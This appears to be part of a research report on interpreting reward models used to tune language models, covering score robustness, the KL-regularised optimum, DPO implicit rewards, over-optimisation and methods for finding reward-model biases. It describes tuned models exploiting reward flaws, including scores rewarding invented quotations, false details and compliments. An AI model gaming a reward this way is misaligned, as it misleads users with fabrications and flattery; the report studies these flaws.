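
In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, and the incorrect ones always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so it had been relying partly on the box. If a tuned model puts its answers in boxes, a reward model's preference for boxed answers could be the reason.

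Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model of their own and measured how far its accuracy fell under each kind of change:

| RewardBench group | Original accuracy | Drop after paraphrase | Average drop after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |

The paraphrases are the fairest test for everyday use, since people rarely put ten quotation marks around a response. But a language model wrote them, and some may have changed the meaning slightly. Wu and colleagues reduced most of these drops by training the reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On Chat, the drop after paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell, to 90.5%.

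Rewording only the prompt seems to affect scores much less than rewording the response. In a later test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each response fixed and scored it with three paraphrases of its prompt. The choice of paraphrase accounted for only 1% to 5% of the total variation in scores for the seven models they report. Before attributing a score gap to the content of two responses, a researcher should paraphrase both responses a few times and check that the same one still scores higher.

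### Comparing two groups of outputs

A single pair of responses is weak evidence about two models, because each model could have written something else. Averaging the scores of several responses from each model makes the result more stable. If the scores of a model's responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, the score of one response will typically differ from the model's true average by about 1 point, but the mean score of 32 responses will typically differ from it by about 0.18.

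In a sound comparison, both models get the same prompts and produce the same number of responses to each. The table illustrates this with invented scores for three prompts and two responses per model to each prompt. Pairing each of the tuned model's responses with each of the reference model's gives four pairings per prompt, and a win is a pairing in which the tuned model's response scores higher.

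| Prompt | Tuned model | Reference model | Mean gap | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 5.2, 4.8 | 4.1, 4.9 | +0.5 | 3 of 4 |
| What should I do after leaving jail? | −1.0, −2.0 | −3.5, −2.5 | +1.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Write a short poem. | 0.6, 1.0 | 1.2, 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 of 4 |

We centre the scores by subtracting the reference model's average for each prompt. On the jail question this average is −3.0, so the tuned model's scores become +2.0 and +1.0, with a mean of +1.5. The raw scores are lowest on this question, but the gap between the two models' average scores is largest. The mean gap over the three prompts is +0.6, and the tuned model wins 8 of the 12 pairings, a win rate of 67%.

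Both the win rate and the mean gap are worth reporting. The win rate depends only on which output scores higher, so it is unaffected by the reward model's scale, but a tiny advantage counts as much as a huge one. The mean gap takes size into account, but a few extreme scores can dominate it. Either figure can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of prompt, as with the poem here, so the results for each kind should appear separately.

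Each figure needs an interval to show how much it depends on the choice of prompts. A common method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 200 prompts at random from a set of 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean gap and win rate. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each figure form its interval. Each prompt should be drawn with all its responses, because ten responses to one question reveal little about how the models differ on other questions.

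Finally, each response's length in tokens should be recorded beside its score, because tuning often changes length and reward models may favor longer text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez adjusted for this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts which response wins from the difference in length, then using its predicted win rate at equal length. In one of their tests, all five reward models they examined in detail favored the longer text, but the adjustment changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points because the paired texts were similar in length. The adjustment could matter far more if a tuned model's answers are twice as long as the reference model's. But there may then be few pairs of similar length to base it on, and some of the extra text may be useful, so the adjusted win rate should be reported alongside the original, not instead of it.

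## How closely should a tuned model follow its reward model?

A language model tuned on a reward model's scores can still write the lower-scoring of two answers most of the time, even if tuning succeeded. The tuning objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would assign to every response. Comparing a real tuned model with this solution shows roughly how much of the model's behaviour the scores account for.

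### The solution of the tuning objective

For a single prompt x, tuning looks for the model π that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both terms are averages over the responses that π writes, so they fit into one expression:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

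−β E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

This would be a KL divergence if the terms π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) added up to 1 over all responses. They usually don't, so we call their sum Z(x) and divide each term by it. The result is a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every model. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) is one of several works that derive the same formula using calculus instead.

 

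*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* describes tuning as keeping the original model and tilting it towards higher rewards. The proof above follows *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). It also shows that any model other than π*, such as one produced by imperfect training, falls short of the best value by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

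The formula is much older than chat models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

Dividing both sides by the reference probability and taking logarithms gives the form that is most useful for explaining outputs:

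log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The left side is the log-ratio, which measures how much more or less probable tuning has made a response. It equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the difference between their log-ratios should equal the reward gap divided by β.

Papers define β differently. In this report, it is always the weight of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses β for the inverse of that weight, so a larger β means more change. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also uses the inverse in its formula for the tuned model, but uses β as the penalty weight when deriving a reward from probabilities. Anyone copying a formula should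 check whether it divides or multiplies the reward by β.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, we multiply the probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. This gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add to about 2.79. We divide each number by that sum to get the tuned probabilities. The table shows these alongside the results for two other values of β.

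| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Tuned, β = 2 | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The best model with β = 1 writes C only about half the time because writing it more often would add more to the penalty than to the reward. Always writing C would give a reward of 2, but the divergence from the reference model would be log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The unchanged reference model scores higher, with an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. The best model has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

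Response B's reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.7, yet with β = 1 its probability falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. With C available, B's reward is slightly too low for its share to grow. An above-average reward therefore doesn't guarantee that tuning made a response more common.

In the second example, the reference model writes a plain answer with probability 0.9 and the same answer with an opening compliment with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the version with the compliment 1 point higher, and β is again 1. The tuned probabilities are about 0.77 and 0.23. Tuning has more than doubled the probability of a compliment, but the model still usually writes the plain answer, which has the lower score. The reward gap would have to be about 2.2 points, the natural logarithm of 9, for the two answers to be equally likely.

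The reward explains the change from the reference model, not the output by itself. This tuned model usually gives a plain answer because the reference model did too, while the reward gap explains why compliments became more frequent. Even when a tuned model's most common answer has the highest score, tuning may not be why it is common, because the reference model may already have given it nearly every time.

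As β approaches zero, the tuned model's probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, but only among those that the reference model could already produce. 

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as a prior on language. In practice, a response that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts will almost never turn up in training, so its reward score has little chance to affect the tuned model.

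### Testing a tuned model against the formula

The formula leads to a direct test of how much a set of scores explains. It needs the tuned model, its reference model and a reward model, and it works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to each prompt, half from the tuned model and half from the reference model. Responses from the tuned model alone would include few of the ones that tuning made rarer.
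2. Calculate the log-ratio of each response.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Centre the log-ratios and the scores for each prompt, which removes the prompt's constant.
5. Plot the log-ratios against the scores and calculate their correlation.

Step 2 can be done one token at a time, because a language model gives a probability to each token in turn. As *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, the log-ratio of a response is the sum, over its tokens, of the tuned model's log-probability minus the reference model's. According to *Advantage Matching* (2026), the log-ratio of a single token at the optimum equals its advantage divided by β. The advantage is how much better that token is than the model's typical choice at that point, counting everything that may follow. A large value can therefore show where in a response tuning had its effect.

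If training had reached the optimum with this reward model alone, all the points would lie on a straight line with a slope of 1/β, but real points will scatter. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in log-ratios that a linear fit to the scores accounts for, so a correlation of 0.6 would mean 36%. Some of that share can come from length. Long responses tend to have more extreme log-ratios because small differences per token add up. A difference of 0.02 per token becomes 2 over a hundred tokens, which makes the whole response about seven times as probable. If the scores also depend on length, the log-ratios and scores can correlate for that reason alone, so it is sensible to repeat the test on responses of similar length.

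A weak correlation has several possible causes besides a poor choice of reward model. Developers may have used other rewards as well, in which case the log-ratio should follow the sum of all the rewards. They may also have replaced the reference model during training. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that makes the current model the new reference after each round, which changes the optimum each time. If three rounds each reached their optimum with the same reward and the same β, the final log-ratio against the original model would rise with the reward at a slope of 3/β instead of 1/β.

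No published study appears to have run this test with a matched reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) may come closest. It correlates the scores of several reward models, including OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, with how much more predictable a response is to one language model than to a panel of others. This can show whether a reward model favours a particular model's style, but not what tuning changed. The cleanrl summarisation models would suit the full test because all three parts are public.

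A researcher can also apply the formula without the tuned model's probabilities. Aouad and colleagues approximate the ideal tuned model by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model and weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty weight, β. The same weights can be used to predict how common a habit should be after tuning. Suppose 5% of the reference model's answers open with a compliment, and the compliment adds exactly 1 point to an answer's score. With β = 1, the formula predicts compliments in 12.5% of the tuned model's answers. If the real figure is 40%, the reward gap is too small to explain it, since that would take about 2.5 points. This method is less reliable when β is small, because a handful of top-scoring samples then carry nearly all the weight.

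### The implicit reward of a DPO model

The formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

DPO puts this expression into the loss that normally trains a reward model. That loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

Training then adjusts the language model itself until its log-ratios fit the preference labels. The implicit reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). In the compliment example, the log-ratios are about −0.16 for the plain answer and 0.84 for the one with the compliment, and their difference equals the reward gap of 1.

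An implicit reward exists even when nobody used DPO. Christian, Thompson and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, any language model can be treated as a tuned version of any other for some reward. The implicit reward is a weak explanation by itself because it is calculated from the tuned model and so fits it perfectly. Plotting log-ratios against it would always produce a straight line. Researchers can learn more by examining which features of a text raise the implicit reward, or whether it agrees with a separate reward model. For single words, Christian and colleagues also had to weight the log-ratios by probability, because the raw values are most extreme for tokens that neither model would ever write.

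The implicit reward is also unreliable for scoring new text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that it consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, which has its own scoring layer. Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated why in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models on the same preference pairs. The table shows how often each kind gave the better response the higher reward.

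| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does worst when the subject stays the same but the wording changes. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written responses of each type. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

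This is because an explicit reward model computes its reward from its internal state, which is similar for two sentences with the same meaning, so learning to score one helps it score the other. An implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, so making an answer more likely to start with "I agree" takes probability away from "Absolutely", even though both express agreement.

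Razin and colleagues also ruled out a popular explanation, that the implicit reward does worse because its model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the explicit reward, although the underlying models could not write any valid routes.

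For a DPO model, this sensitivity to wording is part of what tuning changed, so the implicit reward still measures the change correctly. But a high implicit reward for one phrasing is weak evidence that tuning encouraged the underlying idea. Calculating the reward for several paraphrases shows whether it did.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A tuned model can follow its reward model closely and get worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. Before tuning, a model writes each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The third answer is the least acceptable, but it gets the highest score because it has a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards. The reward model looks sound on ordinary outputs because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Yet by the formula, the bad answer becomes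 more likely than the best one when its reward is higher by more than about 3.2 times β.

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

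The gain in gold score fits a simple function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The function is d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

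Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. With β = 0, the formula would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response, but the runs ended long before that, so the length of training determined how far the model moved. When Gao and colleagues did add a penalty, it worked much like stopping earlier and did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Still, it is a good reason not to expect a slope of exactly 1/β in the log-ratio test.

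Later work found the same pattern in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written marking criteria for medical answers. The score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the score on the training reward's own measure rose to 72%.

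The rise and fall is common, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that a faulty reward model does not always produce it. Adding a constant to every score, for example, does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors do damage when they favour responses that optimisation can reach.

Aouad and colleagues measured how strongly the amount of preference data limits the gains. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a proxy could deliver grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line, though a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%. They found the same growth when they used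 the weighted samples described above instead of best-of-n. Those weights follow the formula by design, so imperfect training cannot be limiting the gains.

For explaining outputs, over-optimisation is a favourable case, because the matched reward model gives high scores to the very faults that need explaining.

### Why tuned models still rank pairs wrongly

Preference-tuned models often give the rejected response in a pair a higher probability than the preferred one, although successful tuning might be expected to do the opposite. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Well-known open models scored below 60% on most common preference datasets.

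They also calculated what perfect tuning would achieve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential of the reward gap equals the odds that a labeler prefers the first response, so the formula becomes

π*(y⁺|x) / π*(y⁻|x) = [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer y⁺. The compliment example shows why even perfect tuning can rank a pair wrongly. A gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the compliment, but the plain answer starts out nine times as likely and stays ahead. The table compares the real and ideal accuracy of four models on one dataset. The ideal depends on β, so the figures are medians over a range of values.

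| Tuned model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted results are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because preferred responses are often longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Adjusting for length brings the models just above 50%. The remaining shortfall may come partly from the choice of data, since the models' developers did not necessarily train them on similar preferences.

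A second experiment avoids that problem. Chen and colleagues tuned models with DPO and measured ranking accuracy on the training pairs themselves. When a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reached its best performance on held-out data, tuning had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

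A model can learn a great deal from a preference pair during DPO and still give the rejected response the higher probability. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one by c, DPO reverses the order only when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.69. Long responses can easily differ by 50 in log-probability, and with β = 0.1 the loss would then have to fall below 0.007.

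A tuned model can have low ranking accuracy even when the reward has strongly influenced it. Ranking accuracy compares the tuned model's probabilities for the two responses, while the reward should appear in the log-ratios of the tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's. A DPO model can have the right implicit reward for a pair and still give the rejected response a higher probability. Someone who compares reward scores with raw probabilities would wrongly conclude that tuning had no effect.

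### When an accurate reward model barely changes the model

The formula describes where training would end, but not how long it would take. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training speed depends on reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses that the language model writes. This variance equals half the average squared difference in reward between two random responses to the same prompt.

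If all the samples score about the same, reinforcement learning has almost no signal to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and correctly ranked responses can have nearly equal scores.

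They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variances could be compared. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly.

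After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.40 with the rise in the true reward. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to make training slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a less accurate reward model leads to over-optimisation sooner.

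The same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another. When Razin and colleagues tuned several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest variance for every language model. Tuning with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not the largest rise in the true reward. An inaccurate reward model can therefore change a language model more than an accurate one does.

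The spread of scores is easy to measure and worth measuring before a researcher attributes a habit to a reward model. The researcher can sample 20 or 30 responses per prompt from the reference model and score them. Large gaps between texts that the reference model never writes are irrelevant. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model scores a kind reply to a released prisoner above an abusive one, but if the reference model was never abusive, that gap could not have affected training.

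## Which features of an output raise its score?

Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, so the gap between their rewards alone does not show which feature caused it. The easiest approach is to look for features that high-scoring responses tend to share. Changing a feature and checking whether the score moves takes more work but gives better evidence.

### Correlating scores with labelled features

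In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured which features go with high scores in Anthropic's HH dataset of 160,800 pairs of chat replies. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every reply for 19 features. Anthropic collected the data to teach models two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model might accidentally learn to reward the other 17, which include eloquence and a positive tone.

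They then fitted a linear regression, which estimates how many points each feature adds to a reply's score:

r(x, y) = a(x) + m₁f₁(x, y) + m₂f₂(x, y) + … + error

Each f is 1 if the reply has that feature and 0 otherwise. The constant a(x) accounts for whatever the two replies to a prompt have in common. Revel and colleagues call each coefficient m a feature imprint. An imprint of 2 for harmlessness means a harmless reply scores 2 points higher, on average, than a harmful reply to the same prompt when their other labelled features match.

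They compared the widely used OpenAssistant DeBERTa reward model described earlier, whose training data included HH, with an older one that OpenAssistant trained without HH.

| Measure | Trained without HH | Trained with HH |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint of harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Imprint of eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| HH pairs in which the reply that people preferred scores higher | 57% | 74% |

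Adding HH to the training data turned a penalty for harmlessness into a large reward and reduced the imprint of eloquence by about 40%. The two models' scores cover similar ranges, so their imprints are roughly comparable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 2.09 means the harmless reply should be preferred about 89% of the time.

The newer model was trained on this dataset, yet in 26% of the pairs it gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. Both models got the same 18% of the pairs wrong, and the newer one also got wrong another 8% that the older one got right.

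Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one reply, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither reply, so many human choices may rest on very small differences.

Revel and colleagues also had a small language model, Mistral 7B, change the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The newer model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong reply rose by 13% when the preferred reply lost its positive tone and by 12% when the rejected reply gained one.

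A regression can control only for labelled features. If harmless replies in HH also contain fewer spelling mistakes, and spelling is not labelled, the imprint of harmlessness will include the effect of spelling. The labels are also uncertain, since Revel and colleagues found that language models disagreed about some of them. A large imprint is a good reason to test a feature, but it does not prove that the feature raises the score.

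### Rewriting one feature at a time

A more direct test uses a counterfactual rewrite, which is a copy of the response with only one feature changed. If the copy scores lower, that feature probably raised the original's score.

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses along 15 features, including harmlessness, correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. They start with two responses and call the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". For each feature, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then edits the text around them to make the chosen response worse or the rejected one better. The reward model then scores the rewrite. If the order of the two responses flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual. Otherwise, it is a semifactual. The share of comparisons that flip shows how sensitive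 the reward model is to that feature.

In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a prompt asks about the owner of a phone number. Both of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa models score a reply that withholds private information above one that tries to identify the owner. Rewriting the preferred reply to be less appropriate, sensitive, relevant, assertive or informative reversed the older model's preference in every case, but only the rewrites for sensitivity and informativeness reversed the newer model's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older model was responding to the reply's manner and helpfulness rather than to the privacy risk.

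Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern across many comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH. They ranked the 15 features by how often changing each one to make the chosen reply worse flipped the preference. The two DeBERTa models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between the older DeBERTa model's ranking and that of OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was 0.68. They say the newer DeBERTa model is the only one of the three that trained on this data, so their method detected a known difference in training.

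Rewrites can also expose faults that an ordinary comparison would miss. For a question about betting on dog fights, the newer DeBERTa model correctly gave a higher score to a reply that avoided the question than to one that engaged with it. The good reply's score fell when GPT-4o rewrote it to discuss the fights, but rose when the rewrite was disrespectful to the user or contained false information. The bad reply's score rose when the rewrite included tips on spotting a winning dog. Jiang and colleagues found that two reward models with 8 billion parameters also favoured disrespectful rewrites.

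Whether an edit flips the preference depends on the original score gap as well as on the feature edited. An edit that lowers the chosen response's score by 3 points doesn't change the order if that response led by 5, but a drop of half a point is enough to reverse a lead of 0.2. Long responses are also harder to flip. Jiang and colleagues could flip the preference from both sides in 69% of the harmlessness comparisons and 80% of the helpfulness ones, but in only 33% of those from HelpSteer2, where responses are about 800 words long. Reporting how far each edit moved the score, as well as whether the order flipped, is therefore useful.

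### Why one rewrite can mislead

Language models often change more than the prompt asks when they rewrite text. A model asked to make a film review more negative may also correct its spelling, so the new score reflects both changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting every response twice.

They tested it with a feature that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that start with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change whether it starts with a vowel, and rewrote the result to reverse that change. The table shows the scores that one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, gave to the three versions of one review.

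| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Starting with a vowel doesn't affect the score in this example. The original starts with a vowel and scores −7.6, while the first rewrite doesn't and scores −5.6, but the 2-point difference arises because GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors without being asked. The second rewrite restores the opening vowel but not the errors, and it also scores −5.6, so the effect of the vowel is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

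RATE estimates the feature's effect on each response's score by subtracting the score of the rewrite without the feature from the score of the rewrite with it. It then averages these differences over many responses. GPT-4o rewrote both texts, so the effects of its tidying and rephrasing tend to cancel out.

As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, and so did the difference in average score between reviews that start with a vowel and those that don't. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

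The correction is valid only if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first condition can easily fail. If GPT-4o lengthens responses when making them more helpful and shortens them when making them less helpful, the changes in length will not cancel out, and the estimated effect of helpfulness will include the effect of length. Reber and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the rewrites and adjusting the instructions, though they admit that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

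When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than in a simple comparison of averages, and the effect of sentiment was larger. They suggest that much of the supposed bias towards long responses may come from how it was measured. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to try to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length. RATE showed less improvement on length than the simple comparison did, and signs that the new model might penalise complexity instead.

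The method is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Adding a feature can change the score by a different amount than removing it, so a researcher has to decide which effect to measure. To find out what tuning encouraged, it makes sense to start with the reference model's responses, because the reward model scored these when training began. If few of them open with a compliment, the relevant measurement is how many points adding one gains. Removing compliments from the tuned model's answers shows how much they contribute to its scores after training.

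### Searching for preferences that nobody suspected

The methods so far can only test features that a researcher has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose features to find reward-model biases, which are consistent preferences for features that do not make responses better. They counted a feature as a bias if adding it raised the average score but a strong language model judge (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) usually preferred the version without it.

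The search works as follows:

1. Several open language models answer prompts on one topic, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads answers to the same prompt along with their scores and proposes features that may separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention reward-model biases, because that might lead it to repeat well-known ones.
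3. Another language model adds each feature to some answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the results with the versions that lack it.
4. The search keeps the features that best combine a gain in score with the judge's disapproval, and a language model proposes variations on them.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for several rounds.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model with the highest published score on RewardBench 2. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in 7 of them. They then tested the candidates on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies, and required a clear result from at least two. Ten candidates had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge.

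The strangest candidate feature was using three spaces between words instead of one. It arose from questions about politics, after the language model detected a typing error in one of the sampled answers. The table shows how the idea developed over the rounds.

| Round | Feature | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
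| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalised the first two features, so testing only those two would have found nothing. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spacing on the other topics, it raised the score on most, but not all, of those with conversational prompts.

More worryingly, the search found that on questions about plausible events that never happened, Skywork-V2-8B tended to give higher scores to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. One rewrite added an invented statement from a video game's developer to an answer that could not confirm a change to the game. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote and tested a new feature by hand, the presence of specific but false details about the made-up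 event. Adding these details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.52 points implies that people would choose the answer with the invented details about 93% of the time.

A feature's effect on the score can also depend on the topic. Of seven formatting features, only bold text raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores on a broad mixture of prompts, but lists also raised them on requests for everyday how-to guides. Someone who wants to know why a tuned model writes so many lists should therefore test the reward model on the kinds of prompt that produce them.

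Wang and colleagues tested how much such a search might miss by planting biases in an ordinary reward model. They added a fixed bonus to its score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings or containing a list, and they added random noise to hide the bonus. The step that proposes features often suggested the right one even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It worked best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal among the answers. They ran only ten trials for each condition, so the success rates are imprecise, and they did not test the later rounds of the search in this way.

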